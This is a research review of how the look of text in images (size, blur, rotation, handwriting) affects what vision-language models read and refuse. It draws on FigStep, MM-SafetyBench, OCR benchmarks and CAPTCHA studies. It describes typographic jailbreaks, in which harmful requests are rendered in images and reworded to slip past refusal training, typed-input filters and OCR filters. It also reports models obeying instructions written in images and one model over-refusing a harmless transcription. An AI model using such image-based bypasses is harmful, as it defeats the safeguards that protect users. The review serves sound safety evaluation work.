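# How the appearance of text in images affects what vision-language models read and refuse

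## How a model reads text in an image, and where its safeguards act

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes both images and typed text as input and answers in text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, copy numbers from scanned invoices and operate web pages from screenshots. Much of this work depends on embedded text, meaning words that reach the model as pixels in an image rather than as typed characters. Embedded text can vary in font, size, angle and background, and is sometimes handwritten.

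Developers train VLMs to refuse harmful requests, and many add filters around the model. They intend these safeguards to cover requests written in images as well as typed ones. Experiments that vary the appearance of the text can test this, but their results are hard to interpret because a model that cannot read a harmful request will not act on it. This harmless outcome, in which no safeguard worked, is safety by failure.

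The term "typographic attack" has two meanings in the literature. It can mean a misleading label that changes what a model says an object is, as when a note reading "lemon" on an apple leads the model to report a lemon. *Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) cites SCAM, a benchmark of such labels, in which misleading words cut performance by up to 42%. The term can also mean an instruction or request written in the image, which the model may carry out. Studies of refusal concern written requests, but they use the term "prompt injection" differently. *FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) reserves it for embedded text that competes with the typed prompt, while *Reading Between the Pixels* also uses it for tests in which the typed prompt tells the model to follow the image.

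### From image to answer

A typical VLM has an image encoder, a connector and a language model, which is usually an existing model already trained on text. Suppose a user uploads a white image of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels with a sentence in black type.

The service first shrinks the image if it exceeds a size limit. For GPT-4o, OpenAI fits the image into a 2,048-pixel square, then reduces the shorter side to 768 pixels if it is still longer than that. This cuts the example square's width by a quarter. GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, takes the square at full size unless the developer selects low detail, which fits it into 512 × 512 pixels. According to Anthropic's *Vision* guide, Claude models before version 4.7 accept up to 1,568 pixels on the long side and up to 1,568 patches, so the square stays at full size.

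The encoder, a neural network, divides the image into small squares called patches, which measure 28 pixels across for Claude and 32 for recent OpenAI models. It turns the patches into vectors (lists of numbers), and some encoders then merge neighbouring vectors to save computation. *DeepSeek-OCR* (Wei, Sun and Li, 2025) describes an encoder that divides a 1,024-pixel square into 4,096 patches and compresses them into 256 vectors. Each vector therefore represents an area of 64 × 64 pixels and all the letters in it.

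The connector maps the vectors into the space where the language model represents words. In the simplest case, it multiplies each vector by a matrix to give it the same length as a word vector. In *Seeing the Threat*, Ren, Dras and Naseem (2025) projected the vectors from an image of a written request and found, for each one, the vocabulary item whose vector pointed in the most similar direction. LLaVA-1.5, an early open model, could not copy the text out when asked, but the resulting 24 × 24 grid contained several words from the request, so embedded text can evidently reach a language model in part.

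The language model then processes the projected vectors together with the typed prompt and writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. No step in this path has to produce a typed copy of the sentence. A separate optical character recognition (OCR) program, which converts an image of text into typed characters, is optional.

### How many pixels a letter keeps

Shrinking an image shrinks its letters by the same factor. For GPT-4o the factor is 768 ÷ 1,024 = 0.75, so 6-pixel type becomes 4.5-pixel type. LLaVA-1.5's encoder has a fixed input of 336 × 336 pixels, so its factor is 0.33. The table shows the resulting sizes for type in the range Balakrishnan and colleagues tested.

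| Font size in a 1,024-pixel square | Claude, or GPT-6 Astra at full size | GPT-4o | GPT-6 Astra, low detail | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 px | 6 px | 4.5 px | 3 px | 2.0 px |
| 10 px | 10 px | 7.5 px | 5 px | 3.3 px |
| 20 px | 20 px | 15 px | 10 px | 6.6 px |
| 28 px | 28 px | 21 px | 14 px | 9.2 px |

Font size is the height from the top of a tall letter such as "h" to the bottom of one that hangs below the line, such as "p". A lowercase "e" takes up only about half of that height. It has three horizontal strokes with two gaps between them, so it needs about five rows of pixels. At a font size of 6 pixels, it has three rows before any resizing and a little over two after GPT-4o resizes the image. The letter becomes a grey smudge, and the model has to infer it from the letters around it.

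Ordinary documents lose detail as well. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* guide uses the example of an A4 page scanned at 130 dots per inch. Both sides are within the pixel limit, but the page needs too many patches (2,145), so the service shrinks it from 1,075 × 1,520 to 924 × 1,307 pixels. Ten-point type drops from about 18 pixels to 15.5, which is still comfortable to read, but the smaller text in footnotes and form fields is closer to becoming illegible. OpenAI's *Getting the Most out of GPT-5.4 for Vision and Document Understanding* gives small email and phone fields as its example of what degrades first.

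Crowding also affects how accurately a model reads. A 28-pixel patch covers about 35 letters across parts of about four lines in 6-pixel type, while in 28-pixel type it covers about two letters. Wei and colleagues tested the effect of crowding on 100 pages of English text. When they shrank each page to 512 × 512 pixels and encoded it as 64 vectors, the model copied out pages of 600 to 700 tokens with 96.5% precision and pages of 1,200 to 1,300 tokens with 59.1%. With a 640-pixel page and 100 vectors, precision on the longer pages rose to 87.1%. The longer group had only four pages, and they suggest that the more complex layout of long documents, as well as blurred letters, may have lowered precision.

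Other changes that make embedded text harder to read act at different points on the path. Blur mixes each pixel with its neighbours before the image reaches the encoder. The heaviest blur in Balakrishnan and colleagues' tests had a standard deviation of five pixels on 20-pixel type, whose strokes are only about two pixels wide. Anthropic warns that heavy JPEG compression also damages text. A rotated letter keeps nearly all its pixels, so the loss probably arises in the encoder, which has learned mostly from upright text. OpenAI lists small and rotated text among its models' known weaknesses, and Anthropic cautions that Claude may hallucinate on low-quality or rotated images. A model may thus misread a sentence and respond fluently to text that isn't in the image.

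### Safeguards along the path

Safeguards differ in what they receive, and two of the common types never receive embedded text at all.

| Safeguard | What it receives | Does embedded text reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on typed input | The typed prompt | Never |
| OCR followed by a text filter | The characters that the OCR program copied out | Only as far as the program can read it |
| Guard model with image input | The image, at the guard's own resolution | Yes, if the guard can read it |
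| Refusal training in the language model | The projected vectors and the typed prompt | Yes, as vectors |
| Output filter | The answer | Never, unless the answer repeats it |

A filter that checks only typed input will miss a harmful request in an image if the typed text is just an innocuous request to respond to the image. An output filter does not check the image either, but this matters less because it checks the model's answer, and the appearance of the text in the image cannot disguise a harmful answer.

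OCR followed by a text filter can fail at either step. Gong and colleagues ran a free OCR program on their test images, and it detected the text in 89% of cases. The filtering step did worse. Llama 2, which they used to classify the extracted text, flagged 40% as harmful, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 30%. The test set explains part of that shortfall, because three of its ten topics are legal, financial and health advice, which a filter for toxic content is unlikely to flag. Gong and colleagues also attribute the much weaker effect of their images on GPT-4V, OpenAI's first widely available VLM, to an OCR check at OpenAI. They could not switch the check off to confirm this, and GPT-4V also differed from the open models in its refusal training.

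A guard model is a separate model that screens inputs or outputs for harmful content. A guard model that accepts images has its own encoder and image size limit, so it may miss small print that the main model can read. Providers can also screen for certain kinds of image. For example, before the model answers, OpenAI blocks CAPTCHAs, which are tests meant to be easy for people and hard for programs.

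Refusal training is the only safeguard inside the model. According to Ren and colleagues, early VLMs such as LLaVA-1.5 inherited almost all of it from their underlying language models, which had learned to refuse typed requests. The developers of Llama 3.2 Vision, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL added further safety training after combining vision with language. A developer can also add a standing instruction to check images for harmful text. When Gong and colleagues did this, the share of questions that got harmful answers fell from 82% to 64% for CogVLM but did not fall for LLaVA-1.5.

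A published result applies only to the safeguards that were running during the test. Balakrishnan and colleagues accessed GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large 3 through Microsoft's Azure service with its guardrails turned off. Their figures therefore measure the models' own refusals, and a product with filters could behave differently.

### What the studies count

Transcription accuracy measures only reading, as the share of characters or words in an image that a model or program copies correctly. The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines, and the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which a judge finds that the model gave harmful help. Over-refusal means declining a harmless request. Ren and colleagues found a clear case in which Llama 3.2 Vision refused to report the text in an image and replied that it could not provide a person's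 identity, though the image showed no person.

The ASR and the refusal rate need not add up to 100%. Some studies compute one by subtracting the other from 100%, which counts every reply without a refusal phrase as a successful attack. Ren and colleagues instead sorted replies into refusals, harmful help and replies that did neither. For Llama 3.2 Vision on images of written requests, they labelled 12% as refusals of some kind, 4% as harmful help and 84% as not following the instruction. Subtracting the refusal rate from 100% would have given an ASR of 88%. Their labels are imperfect too, because Ren and colleagues attribute much of the 84% to the same misplaced replies about identity, which a simpler count might record as refusals.

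The text-only baseline is the result of typing the same request with no image attached. Without this baseline, a high attack success rate on images could mean that the model rarely refuses such requests even when they are typed.

Reading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so most studies use a judge model. Balakrishnan and colleagues used GPT-4o. For each answer, they gave it a statement of the harmful intent, up to 2,500 characters of the reply and a list of criteria, and it returned true or false with a one-sentence reason. Any information that could help someone with bad intentions counted as a success, even if it came with warnings. Refusals, bare safety warnings and complete changes of subject counted as failures. The judge did not receive the image. A refusal and a reply that the image was too blurred to read would both have scored false, so a low ASR from such a judge does not show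 which happened.

Automated judges also disagree with people enough to affect results. On 50 questions, Gong and colleagues found by hand that three models gave harmful answers in 92%, 90% and 82% of cases, while an automated judge found 72%, 72% and 64%. In *MM-SafetyBench*, however, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) judged GPT-4's verdicts to be on a par with those of three engineers. It is safer to compare results within a study that uses one judge throughout than to compare results between studies. Some newer benchmarks report several scores instead of one. In *MME-Safety*, for example, Shi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) rate 17 models separately on the reliability of their responses, their exposure to risk and the quality of their defensive behaviour.

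### The first studies of written requests

A study by Gong and colleagues, first circulated in 2023 and formally published in 2025, drew wide attention to requests written in images. They put 500 questions on ten forbidden topics to six open models, both as typed text and as images, and checked the answers by hand. The average attack success rate (ASR) was 82.5% with images and 44.8% with text alone. A question counted as a success if any of five attempts produced a harmful answer, which raises both figures.

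Safety by failure also lowered the baseline rate of harmful answers. CogVLM gave harmful answers to only 8.2% of typed questions, mostly because it handled prompts without an image badly and replied that the image contained no such information. Without CogVLM, the average rates are 81.6% for questions shown in images and 52.1% for typed questions, and the gap narrows from 38 points to 29.

The images also differed from the typed questions in wording. In a smaller test on 50 questions, Gong and colleagues typed out everything in the image version, and LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful help on 60% of the questions, compared with 92% when the request was in the image. When they put the original question in the image without rewording it, LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful help on none. Putting the request in an image therefore increased harmful help only when the request was also reworded.

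*MM-SafetyBench*, published in 2024, covered 13 scenarios and 12 models. Liu and colleagues moved the key phrase of each request into an image and typed the rest. For the smaller version of LLaVA-1.5, the average attack success rate rose from 41.0% with typed text to 71.5%. The rise was larger for plainly criminal requests, from 5% to 79%. The average rose less because the model already answered most questions on law, finance and health. Liu and colleagues also reported the refusal rate separately and warned that some models with a low attack success rate had merely misread the image or gone off topic.

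Both teams used large, clean print. Gong and colleagues' standard letters were 80 pixels high in a 760-pixel square, and are still about 35 pixels high after LLaVA-1.5's encoder shrinks them. Liu and colleagues used 90-pixel black type on white throughout. Neither study used enough renderings (a rendering is typed text turned into an image with a chosen font, size, resolution and layout) to show how appearance affects a model's responses. Gong and colleagues came closest when they tried random colours, noise and handwriting on 50 questions. Handwriting cut the ASR of one model, MiniGPT-4, from 72% to 22%. They did not measure how much of the handwriting MiniGPT-4 could read, so the ASR could have dropped because the model refused more often or because it read less of the text.

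## What character-recognition tests show about degraded print and handwriting

OCR researchers have tested how well models read harmless text, without testing refusal. Their tests show which changes to an image make a model miss or misread words, and how many. They also show that a model can produce a well-formed transcription of barely legible text, so it is hard to judge legibility from the transcription alone.

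### Resolution

*Context-Independent OCR with Multimodal LLMs* (Inoue, 2025) tested how well models read text without context by showing them one Japanese character at a time. The test used 100 of the 2,136 kanji in common use, from simple to intricate, each rendered in the same standard font at 40, 20, 15 and 10 pixels across. These sizes roughly match 10-point type scanned at 300, 150, 112.5 and 75 pixels per inch (ppi). At 300 ppi, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were about as accurate as Azure Computer Vision, Microsoft's conventional OCR service. Below 150 ppi, they were less accurate than Azure.

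Some errors had nothing to do with resolution. GPT-4o misread 19 characters at all four sizes, including the character for "one", a single horizontal stroke that it often took for a hyphen. Both VLMs misread intricate characters slightly more often than simple ones, but Azure did not. The exact threshold may not apply to other scripts or models. English probably stays legible at smaller sizes because Latin letters pack fewer strokes into the same space than kanji do, and newer models may read smaller type than these two from early 2025.

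Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with whole English questions in *Reading, Not Thinking*. They rendered school science questions as 1,280 × 720 pixel images and shrank them step by step. Most models kept their accuracy down to half the original resolution, then lost it quickly. The accuracy of InternVL3.5, which has a component for handling different resolutions, stayed level throughout.

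### Blur, distortion and colour

In *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) built a benchmark called OCR-Robust from 812 images. Each image has a question that a model can answer only by reading the image and reasoning about it. One part of the benchmark has 482 images of documents, receipts, street signs, handwritten notes and the like, and the other has 330 images of charts, tables and geometry diagrams.

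A pilot tested six models on 100 questions with 18 kinds of degradation. The strength of each degradation was adjusted so that the altered images differed from the originals by the same amount on a learned measure of visible difference, but the losses still varied greatly.

| Degradation | Average share of clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|
| Pixelation | 46% |
| Glass blur (as if through textured glass) | 45% |
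| Elastic distortion | 31% |
| Motion blur | 29% |
| Out-of-focus blur | 27% |
| Slight rotation | 14% |
| Gaussian noise | 12% |
| Lower contrast | 4% |

Recognition accuracy fell most when changes broke up or smeared the strokes, and fell little when the shapes stayed intact. So two images can look equally degraded to a person, yet one can reduce a model's accuracy several times as much as the other.

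For the full benchmark, Cheng and colleagues kept five types of degradation: glass blur, motion blur, elastic distortion, snow, and a colour shift that moves the image's red, green and blue layers a few pixels apart. They tested 18 systems on images with each type at three strengths. Worst-case retention is a system's accuracy under the most damaging of these 15 conditions, divided by its accuracy on clean images.

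| System | Clean accuracy, documents and similar | Worst-case retention | Clean accuracy, charts, tables and diagrams | Worst-case retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.7% | 92.0% | 71.5% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.7% | 79.9% | 71.8% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 79.7% | 87.5% | 78.2% | 62.4% |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, then GPT-5.1 | 52.9% | 75.3% | 26.4% | 80.5% |

Across all systems, worst-case retention averaged 82.6% on documents and similar images and 67.6% on charts, tables and diagrams. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking had the highest clean accuracy on charts, tables and diagrams but lost more than a third of it in its worst condition, so a good score on clean images doesn't guarantee a good score on degraded ones. The last row is a pipeline in which an OCR model transcribes the text and GPT-5.1 answers from the transcript alone. GPT-5.1 did better when given the clean images directly,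 scoring 60.6% on documents and 49.7% on charts, tables and diagrams.

Degradations can also compound. In a small follow-up with GPT-5.1, pixelation and snow together lowered accuracy by 12.7 points, nearly twice the sum of their separate effects. Several other pairs lowered accuracy by less than the sum.

OCR-Robust is of limited use for studying refusals, for two reasons. It scores answers, so a lower score may come from misreading or from poor reasoning about text that the model read correctly. Cheng and colleagues also left pixelation out of the main test because it made characters unrecognisable even at moderate strength. That was sensible for a test of reasoning, but studying refusals requires knowing exactly where text becomes unrecognisable. CAPTCHAs made of distorted text come closer to that point.

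### Handwriting

*OmniHandwritingOCR* (Guo, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) tested 13 systems on 77,572 images of handwritten English, Chinese and mathematical formulas. About 46,000 images came from public collections and the rest from students' compositions and mathematics answer sheets. Each system was prompted for a plain transcription.

The main error measure in character-recognition tests is the character error rate, which is the number of character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the output into the true text, divided by the length of the true text. The word error rate is calculated the same way, using words instead of characters. Either rate can exceed 100% if a model adds enough text that isn't in the image.

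| Model | English, character error | English, word error | Chinese, character error | Hardest multi-line formulas, character error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 16.4% | 28.4% | 11.9% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 16.0% | 28.2% | 10.4% | 54.9% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 31.9% | 43.9% | 75.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26.1% | 42.7% | 95.2% | 73.2% |
| DeepSeek-VL2-27B | 27.9% | 42.7% | 133.9% | 93.9% |

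Qwen3-VL-8B had the best overall score, yet it got more than a quarter of English words wrong. The ranking changes with the material. Gemma-3-27B trailed GPT-4o in character error by only six points on English but by more than 50 on Chinese, so legibility measured in one language is a poor guide to legibility in another.

These rates overstate the difficulty of ordinary handwriting because Guo and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-VL-72B on about 160,000 public samples and discarded those it read easily. They also used GPT-4o's errors when sorting the students' formulas by difficulty, which puts GPT-4o at a disadvantage on the hardest group.

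A handwriting font is far easier for models to read than real handwriting. Sun and colleagues rendered questions in a font called Priestacy and asked two models to transcribe them. Qwen3-VL-8B had a word error rate of 0.9–2.7%, about a tenth or less of its rate on the real English handwriting samples. A font repeats the same letter shapes in straight lines, without the irregular letters, run-together strokes and crossed-out words of real handwriting. Results from a safety test that uses a handwriting font therefore may not hold for a photographed handwritten note.

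Guo and colleagues also told annotators to keep the writers' own mistakes in the reference text, but several models corrected them. For example, a model might replace a wrong number in a student's calculation with the right one. The output then looks more competent than a faithful copy, but it includes a number the student didn't write.

### How a model fills in words it cannot see

A VLM chooses each token using two sources of evidence, the image vectors and the surrounding words. They combine roughly as if their odds were multiplied. Suppose the visible strokes of a blurred word fit "form" ten times as well as "farm", but the rest of the sentence makes "farm" 1,000 times as likely as "form". The combined odds favour "farm" by 100 to 1, so the model writes "farm". People read in much the same way, and the guess is usually right. The problem comes when someone takes the output as proof that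 the model read the word from the image.

Researchers can measure this reliance by making the context useless. Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) did this in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* with DeepSeek-OCR, Wei and colleagues' model that compresses pages into a small number of vectors. They rendered several versions of each of 112 English pages. In one, they replaced key words with absurd ones of similar shape. In another, they shuffled the letters of 10% of the words, and in the last they replaced all the text with strings of random letters.

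| Text on the page | Precision with 64 vectors | With 100 vectors | With 256 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 88.0% | 95.2% | 97.9% |
| Absurd key words | 76.8% | 91.6% | 97.3% |
| Letters shuffled in 10% of words | 76.7% | 86.6% | 94.0% |
| Random letters | 19.8% | 42.1% | 61.7% |

The widely quoted fall from about 90% to 20% applies to the most compressed setting. With more vectors, DeepSeek-OCR relied less on context, but its precision on random letters reached only 61.7%. It guessed at some words, reading "ayreadl" as "already", "eepetadr" as "expected" and "Squeaker" as "Square".

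Liang and colleagues conclude that most of the accuracy in the compressed settings comes from guessing. The figures don't quite establish that, because a model that infers a word from half its strokes has still used the image. Random strings in mixed case are also harder to see, since a small "o" and a capital "O" differ only in size, but this explains little of the drop. On the same pages, PaddleOCR-v5, a conventional system that separates finding text from recognising it, fell only from 94.4% to 89.5%, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a large general VLM, fell from 98.7% to 56.8%.

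In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) report smaller numbers from a milder test. They altered about 5% of the characters in 1,455 pages of English, Chinese and Korean text, then rendered the pages in clear 9-point type. They scrambled the inner letters of some words, replaced others with random letters, or swapped in characters of similar shape. Every character remained legible, so a careful reader could copy the page exactly.

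On the English pages, the alterations raised the word error rate by at most 0.7 points for two conventional OCR programs and by up to 6.9 points for InternVL3.5-4B. Gemini 3 Flash was as steady as the conventional programs, with a rise of at most 0.2 points, but that figure excludes 44 of the 500 pages because the model failed on at least one version of each. A model with strong language ability therefore doesn't necessarily rewrite the text it reads.

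Lee and colleagues also checked what the models wrote when they misread a scrambled word. The conventional programs never produced the original word. olmOCR, a VLM trained to read documents, misread only 4.8% of scrambled words, but 58.6% of those errors were the original word, so it restored about 3% of all scrambled words. In a separate test, Qwen3-VL-4B had to name one highlighted word. It restored 8–10% of scrambled words of four to six letters and none of eight letters or more. Some of its other errors were prominent words from elsewhere on the page.

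Scrambling some words on a page also made the models misread more of the unaltered words. Accuracy on clean pages did not predict the size of this effect. Qwen3.5-4B and Gemini 3 Flash both got 0.35% of words wrong on clean English pages, but when some words were scrambled, their error rates on the unaltered words were 2.18% and 0.41%, respectively.

### Text that is really missing

Unlike those tests, *Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines what models do when the image no longer shows what some characters were. Its benchmark, KIE-HVQA, has 400 questions about identity cards, receipts and invoices, with characters in the answers blurred or covered. The researchers sorted the characters into clear, partly hidden but still recognisable to a person, and unrecognisable. A correct answer includes the first two kinds and leaves a space for each character of the third.

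Models tended to fill in text they could not see. On a combined score out of 100 for how closely their output matched the correct answer, GPT-4o got 30.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 35.0. He et al. then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on degraded text, rewarding it for leaving out what it could not see. It scored 58.1, and its results on three ordinary reading tasks barely changed, so a model can learn to leave gaps without losing its ability to read.

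The scores are a poor guide to how often models invent text. GPT-4o scored higher on unclear characters (36.1) than on clear ones (22.8), although poor visibility should lower scores. The scores probably also depend on how well a model reports its answer in the required format, which the trained model had practised. The labels are also somewhat uncertain, because He and colleagues used other models to check which degraded characters were still visible.

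DeepSeek-OCR can produce fluent text that does not match the page. Liang and colleagues fitted increasing amounts of a story about an old phonograph into a single image in the 256-vector setting. At 2,500 tokens, the transcription was almost perfect. At 3,000 tokens, it began with an invented sentence about the growth of the internet. At 8,000 tokens, the output was a statement that the text was a placeholder for an image and contained nothing relevant. A reader without the original would have had no reason to suspect the sentence about the internet, and could easily have mistaken the last output for a considered judgement about the image.

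### The same question, typed and rendered

A model that reads text in an image correctly may still handle it differently from typed text. Sun and colleagues gave seven models the same benchmark questions as typed text and as images. They also tested a two-step version, in which the model copied out the text from the image and then answered from its copy, without the image. The table shows the results on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

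| Model | Typed | Rendered | Copied out first, then answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8% | 96.5% | 68.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3% | 95.3% | 94.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6% | 30.7% | 94.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0% | 42.5% | 87.9% |

Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell 63 points when problems were shown as images, and recovered fully when the model copied out each problem first. The model could evidently read the text. The difference was in how much working it wrote, an average of 617 characters for typed problems and 32 for rendered ones. When Sun and colleagues added a line to the image asking the model to think step by step, its accuracy rose to 87.0%.

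They conclude that image input suppresses reasoning, but note that their evidence does not fully establish the cause. InternVL3-8B is a partial exception, because its answers to rendered GSM8K problems were slightly longer than its answers to typed ones, yet it still lost 35 points. The location of the instructions also mattered. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 94.9% when the whole task was in the image and 4.5% when the problem was in the image and the instructions were typed. Changing the typed prompt can therefore greatly change results even when the text in the image is just as legible.

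The gap also depends on the kind of image. On questions about scientific papers, almost all the models did better with images of the original pages than with typed text, and GPT-5.2's score rose from 51.9% to 77.3%. Sun and colleagues suggest that the models were trained on many such pages and few plain renderings of black text on a white canvas. Many safety tests use such plain renderings.

Sun and colleagues also compared their default font with inverted colours, a typewriter-style font and the handwriting font. The choice could shift accuracy by up to 38 points, and only handwriting lowered it on average. The handwriting was still legible to the models. In a check on 50 questions for each of six combinations of model and benchmark, they copied the text with word error rates of 0.9% to 6.1% and answered 42% to 92% of the questions correctly. Within each combination, the model was not significantly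 more likely to give wrong answers to the questions it had copied less accurately.

Across all models and benchmarks in the two-step test, the correlation between word error rate and accuracy was r = 0.163. If misreading caused the failures, accuracy would fall as word error rate rose, and the correlation would be strongly negative. Instead, word error rate accounts for under 3% of the variation in accuracy (0.163² ≈ 0.027). But the correlation pools easy and hard benchmarks, so differences in question difficulty could mask the effect of misreading. The question-by-question check avoids this problem but is small.

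### One misread word

An average error rate can also hide an error that changes the answer. In a 40-word mathematics problem, a model that misreads "25%" as "26%" has a word error rate of 2.5% and gets the answer wrong, while one that drops "the" six times has a rate of 15% and probably gets it right. Sun and colleagues suggest that errors in a few critical tokens, such as operators and variable names, may matter more than the overall rate, and their handwriting check was too small to rule this out.

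If a model misreads only one word in a 20-word request, its word accuracy is 95%. But if that word named a dangerous object and the model read something innocuous instead, the request it has read is harmless, so it has nothing to refuse. This error is more likely when the dangerous word is rare and a common word fits the context.

Small error rates add up over a sentence. If a model reads each word correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it reads a 20-word sentence without a mistake about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Real errors tend to cluster, so the true share may be higher, but a model with 95% word accuracy can still misread part of many requests.

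### A legibility curve for each model

Safety researchers can use these methods to measure legibility before they measure refusal. They can render harmless sentences in each font size, blur level or style they plan to test, ask the model to copy them out, and plot transcription accuracy against the strength of the change. Each model needs its own legibility curve because models differ so much under the same conditions. The images must go through the same service, at the same size, as those in the safety test.

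The choice of test sentences determines what the curve measures. A model can guess words in ordinary prose from context, while random letters remove context that a real request would provide. At its most compressed setting, DeepSeek-OCR scores 88% on ordinary prose and 20% on random letters. A reasonable compromise is to use natural sentences in which the important word is hard to predict, such as one of several equally plausible objects, and to score that word separately. Asking a few harmless questions in the same renderings would show whether the model can also act on what it reads.

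Copying is an imperfect measure of legibility, even with harmless text. In 15 of the 300 handwriting transcriptions that Sun and colleagues collected, the model ignored the request to copy and followed an instruction written in the image. With harmful text, a model may also decline to copy words it can read, which would make them look illegible.

A legibility curve can show that a model probably read the words of a request, but not whether it would recognise the request as harmful. The tests used school problems, receipts, web pages and stories, which contained nothing to refuse. Two models with identical curves could still differ in whether they refuse the same harmful request, even in clear type.

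## What CAPTCHA studies show about text that people read and machines do not

Ordinary OCR tests rarely check whether people can also read the degraded images. CAPTCHA researchers often do, because a text CAPTCHA works only if people can read it and programs cannot. Their studies show how much people and programs differ in what they can read, though many of the scores also depend on skills other than reading.

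### The original idea

*Building Segmentation Based Human-Friendly Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)* (Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues, 2005) traces the first CAPTCHA to 1997, when a laboratory at the computer maker DEC built one to stop programs from submitting web addresses to the AltaVista search engine. Later designs protected email sign-ups and ticket sales. Website visitors had to read and type a string of distorted characters, often crossed by lines.

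Chellapilla and colleagues wanted people to pass about 90% of the time and programs to pass no more than once in 10,000 attempts. The limit for programs is so strict because they can retry very easily.

Dictionary words made the test easier for programs. An early Yahoo CAPTCHA called EZ-Gimpy used about 561 words, so a blind guess succeeded about 18 times as often as the target allowed. In *Breaking a Visual CAPTCHA*, Mori and Malik describe a program that identified the EZ-Gimpy word 92% of the time.

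### Finding letters and naming them

Chellapilla and colleagues divided solving a CAPTCHA into segmentation (finding each character in the right order) and recognition (naming it). They wrote a simple segmentation program for each of six CAPTCHA designs and trained a neural network for recognition. If the program segments a share *s* of images correctly and the network names each character correctly with probability *r*, together they solve a string of *n* characters with probability *s* × *r*ⁿ.

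| CAPTCHA | Average length | Images segmented correctly | Characters recognised | Whole strings solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailblocks | 7 | 88.8% | 95.9% | 66.2% |
| Register.com | 5 | 95.4% | 87.1% | 47.8% |
| Yahoo, second version | 5 | 58.4% | 95.2% | 45.7% |
| Yahoo, first version (EZ-Gimpy) | 4.8 | 56.2% | 90.3% | 34.4% |
| Ticketmaster | 6.2 | 16.6% | 82.3% | 4.9% |
| Google | 6.5 | 10.2% | 89.3% | 4.9% |

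Google's letters were close together and often touched. The same network would have solved about 48% of Google's strings with perfect segmentation, but only 10% with perfect recognition and its actual segmentation. The two hardest designs still let automated attacks succeed far more often than the target of one in 10,000.

In a second paper, *Computers beat Humans at Single Character Recognition* (2005), the same researchers gave 44 people and a neural network single characters in boxes, so neither had to locate the characters. The network matched or beat people on all seven kinds of distortion and clutter. When small ripples bent the strokes, people read poorly at the two strongest settings, while the network still identified more than 96% of characters at the strongest. Thick lines across a character made both less accurate because they hid parts of it.

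The comparison favoured the network, which had trained on 90,000 characters with the kind of distortion used in the test. Commercial OCR programs of the time were built for clean scans and read text with the same distortions poorly. Whether a machine could read the text thus depended on what the program had learned to read as well as on the image.

*CAPTURE* (Zhang and Zhou, 2025) cites 2014 figures in which programs solved over 99% of text CAPTCHAs and people solved 33%. The human figure probably comes from unusually hard examples, since people scored at least 87% on text CAPTCHAs in the paper's own tests. CAPTCHA designers have since turned to picture selection, sliders and reasoning puzzles. VLMs don't segment text into letters as a separate step, so the old results on touching letters may not apply to them.

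### Three benchmarks with different puzzles

Three recent benchmarks appear to disagree about how well VLMs solve CAPTCHAs. Zhang and Zhou tested 11 models on 25 types of puzzle and concluded that the models perform poorly. *MCA-Bench* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) covered 20 types and reported pass rates from a few per cent to above 96%. *COGNITION* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven model configurations on 18 types and concluded that models can already solve most object-recognition puzzles.

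Much of the disagreement comes from the mix of puzzles. In CAPTURE, the average model solved 84% of word puzzles and 1% of jigsaws, so adding jigsaws would lower the overall score without any change in reading ability. Only a few puzzle types in CAPTURE and MCA-Bench require reading distorted text, and none in COGNITION do. The table gives the results for text puzzles. MCA-Bench allowed two attempts.

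| Text puzzle | People | Models without extra training | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTURE, words | 99.8% | 66.7–95.3% | not tested |
| CAPTURE, letters and digits | 87.4% | 38.1–66.7% | not tested |
| MCA-Bench, distorted words | 88.5% | 2.0–96.0% | 98.5% |
| MCA-Bench, classic character strings | 93.0% | 2.5–14.0% | 32.5% |
| MCA-Bench, arithmetic in characters | 99.0% | 32.0–36.5% | 70.0% |

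Models did much better on words than on strings of characters. Context probably helps, as it did for DeepSeek-OCR, which read ordinary prose far better than random letters. CAPTURE's strings are also case-sensitive and include lookalikes such as "0" and "O", which people confuse too.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 2.0% on distorted words before fine-tuning, while the other three models scored 92–96%. Fine-tuning raised its score to 98.5% using images only 224 pixels square, so the letters were still readable in the image. The original model may have been bad at recognising distorted shapes, answered in the wrong format or declined to answer, and the pass rate doesn't show which.

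CAPTURE's scores are also less precise than the size of its collection implies. The collection has more than 2,400 images of each text type, but nearly all the models' scores on these types are multiples of 1/21. This suggests that each model was tested on about 21 images per type, in which case one image changes a score by almost five percentage points.

Failures in COGNITION often had little to do with recognition. First-attempt scores averaged 42.3% and were lowest on tasks such as counting dice and clicking an exact spot. In a puzzle that required clicking icons in a given order, GPT-5 generally named the right order but missed the icons, by about 40 to 300 pixels in one example. When Wang and colleagues changed an animal-selection puzzle to require clicks on every visible eye, GPT-5's score fell from over 95% to zero, although the pictures stayed clear.

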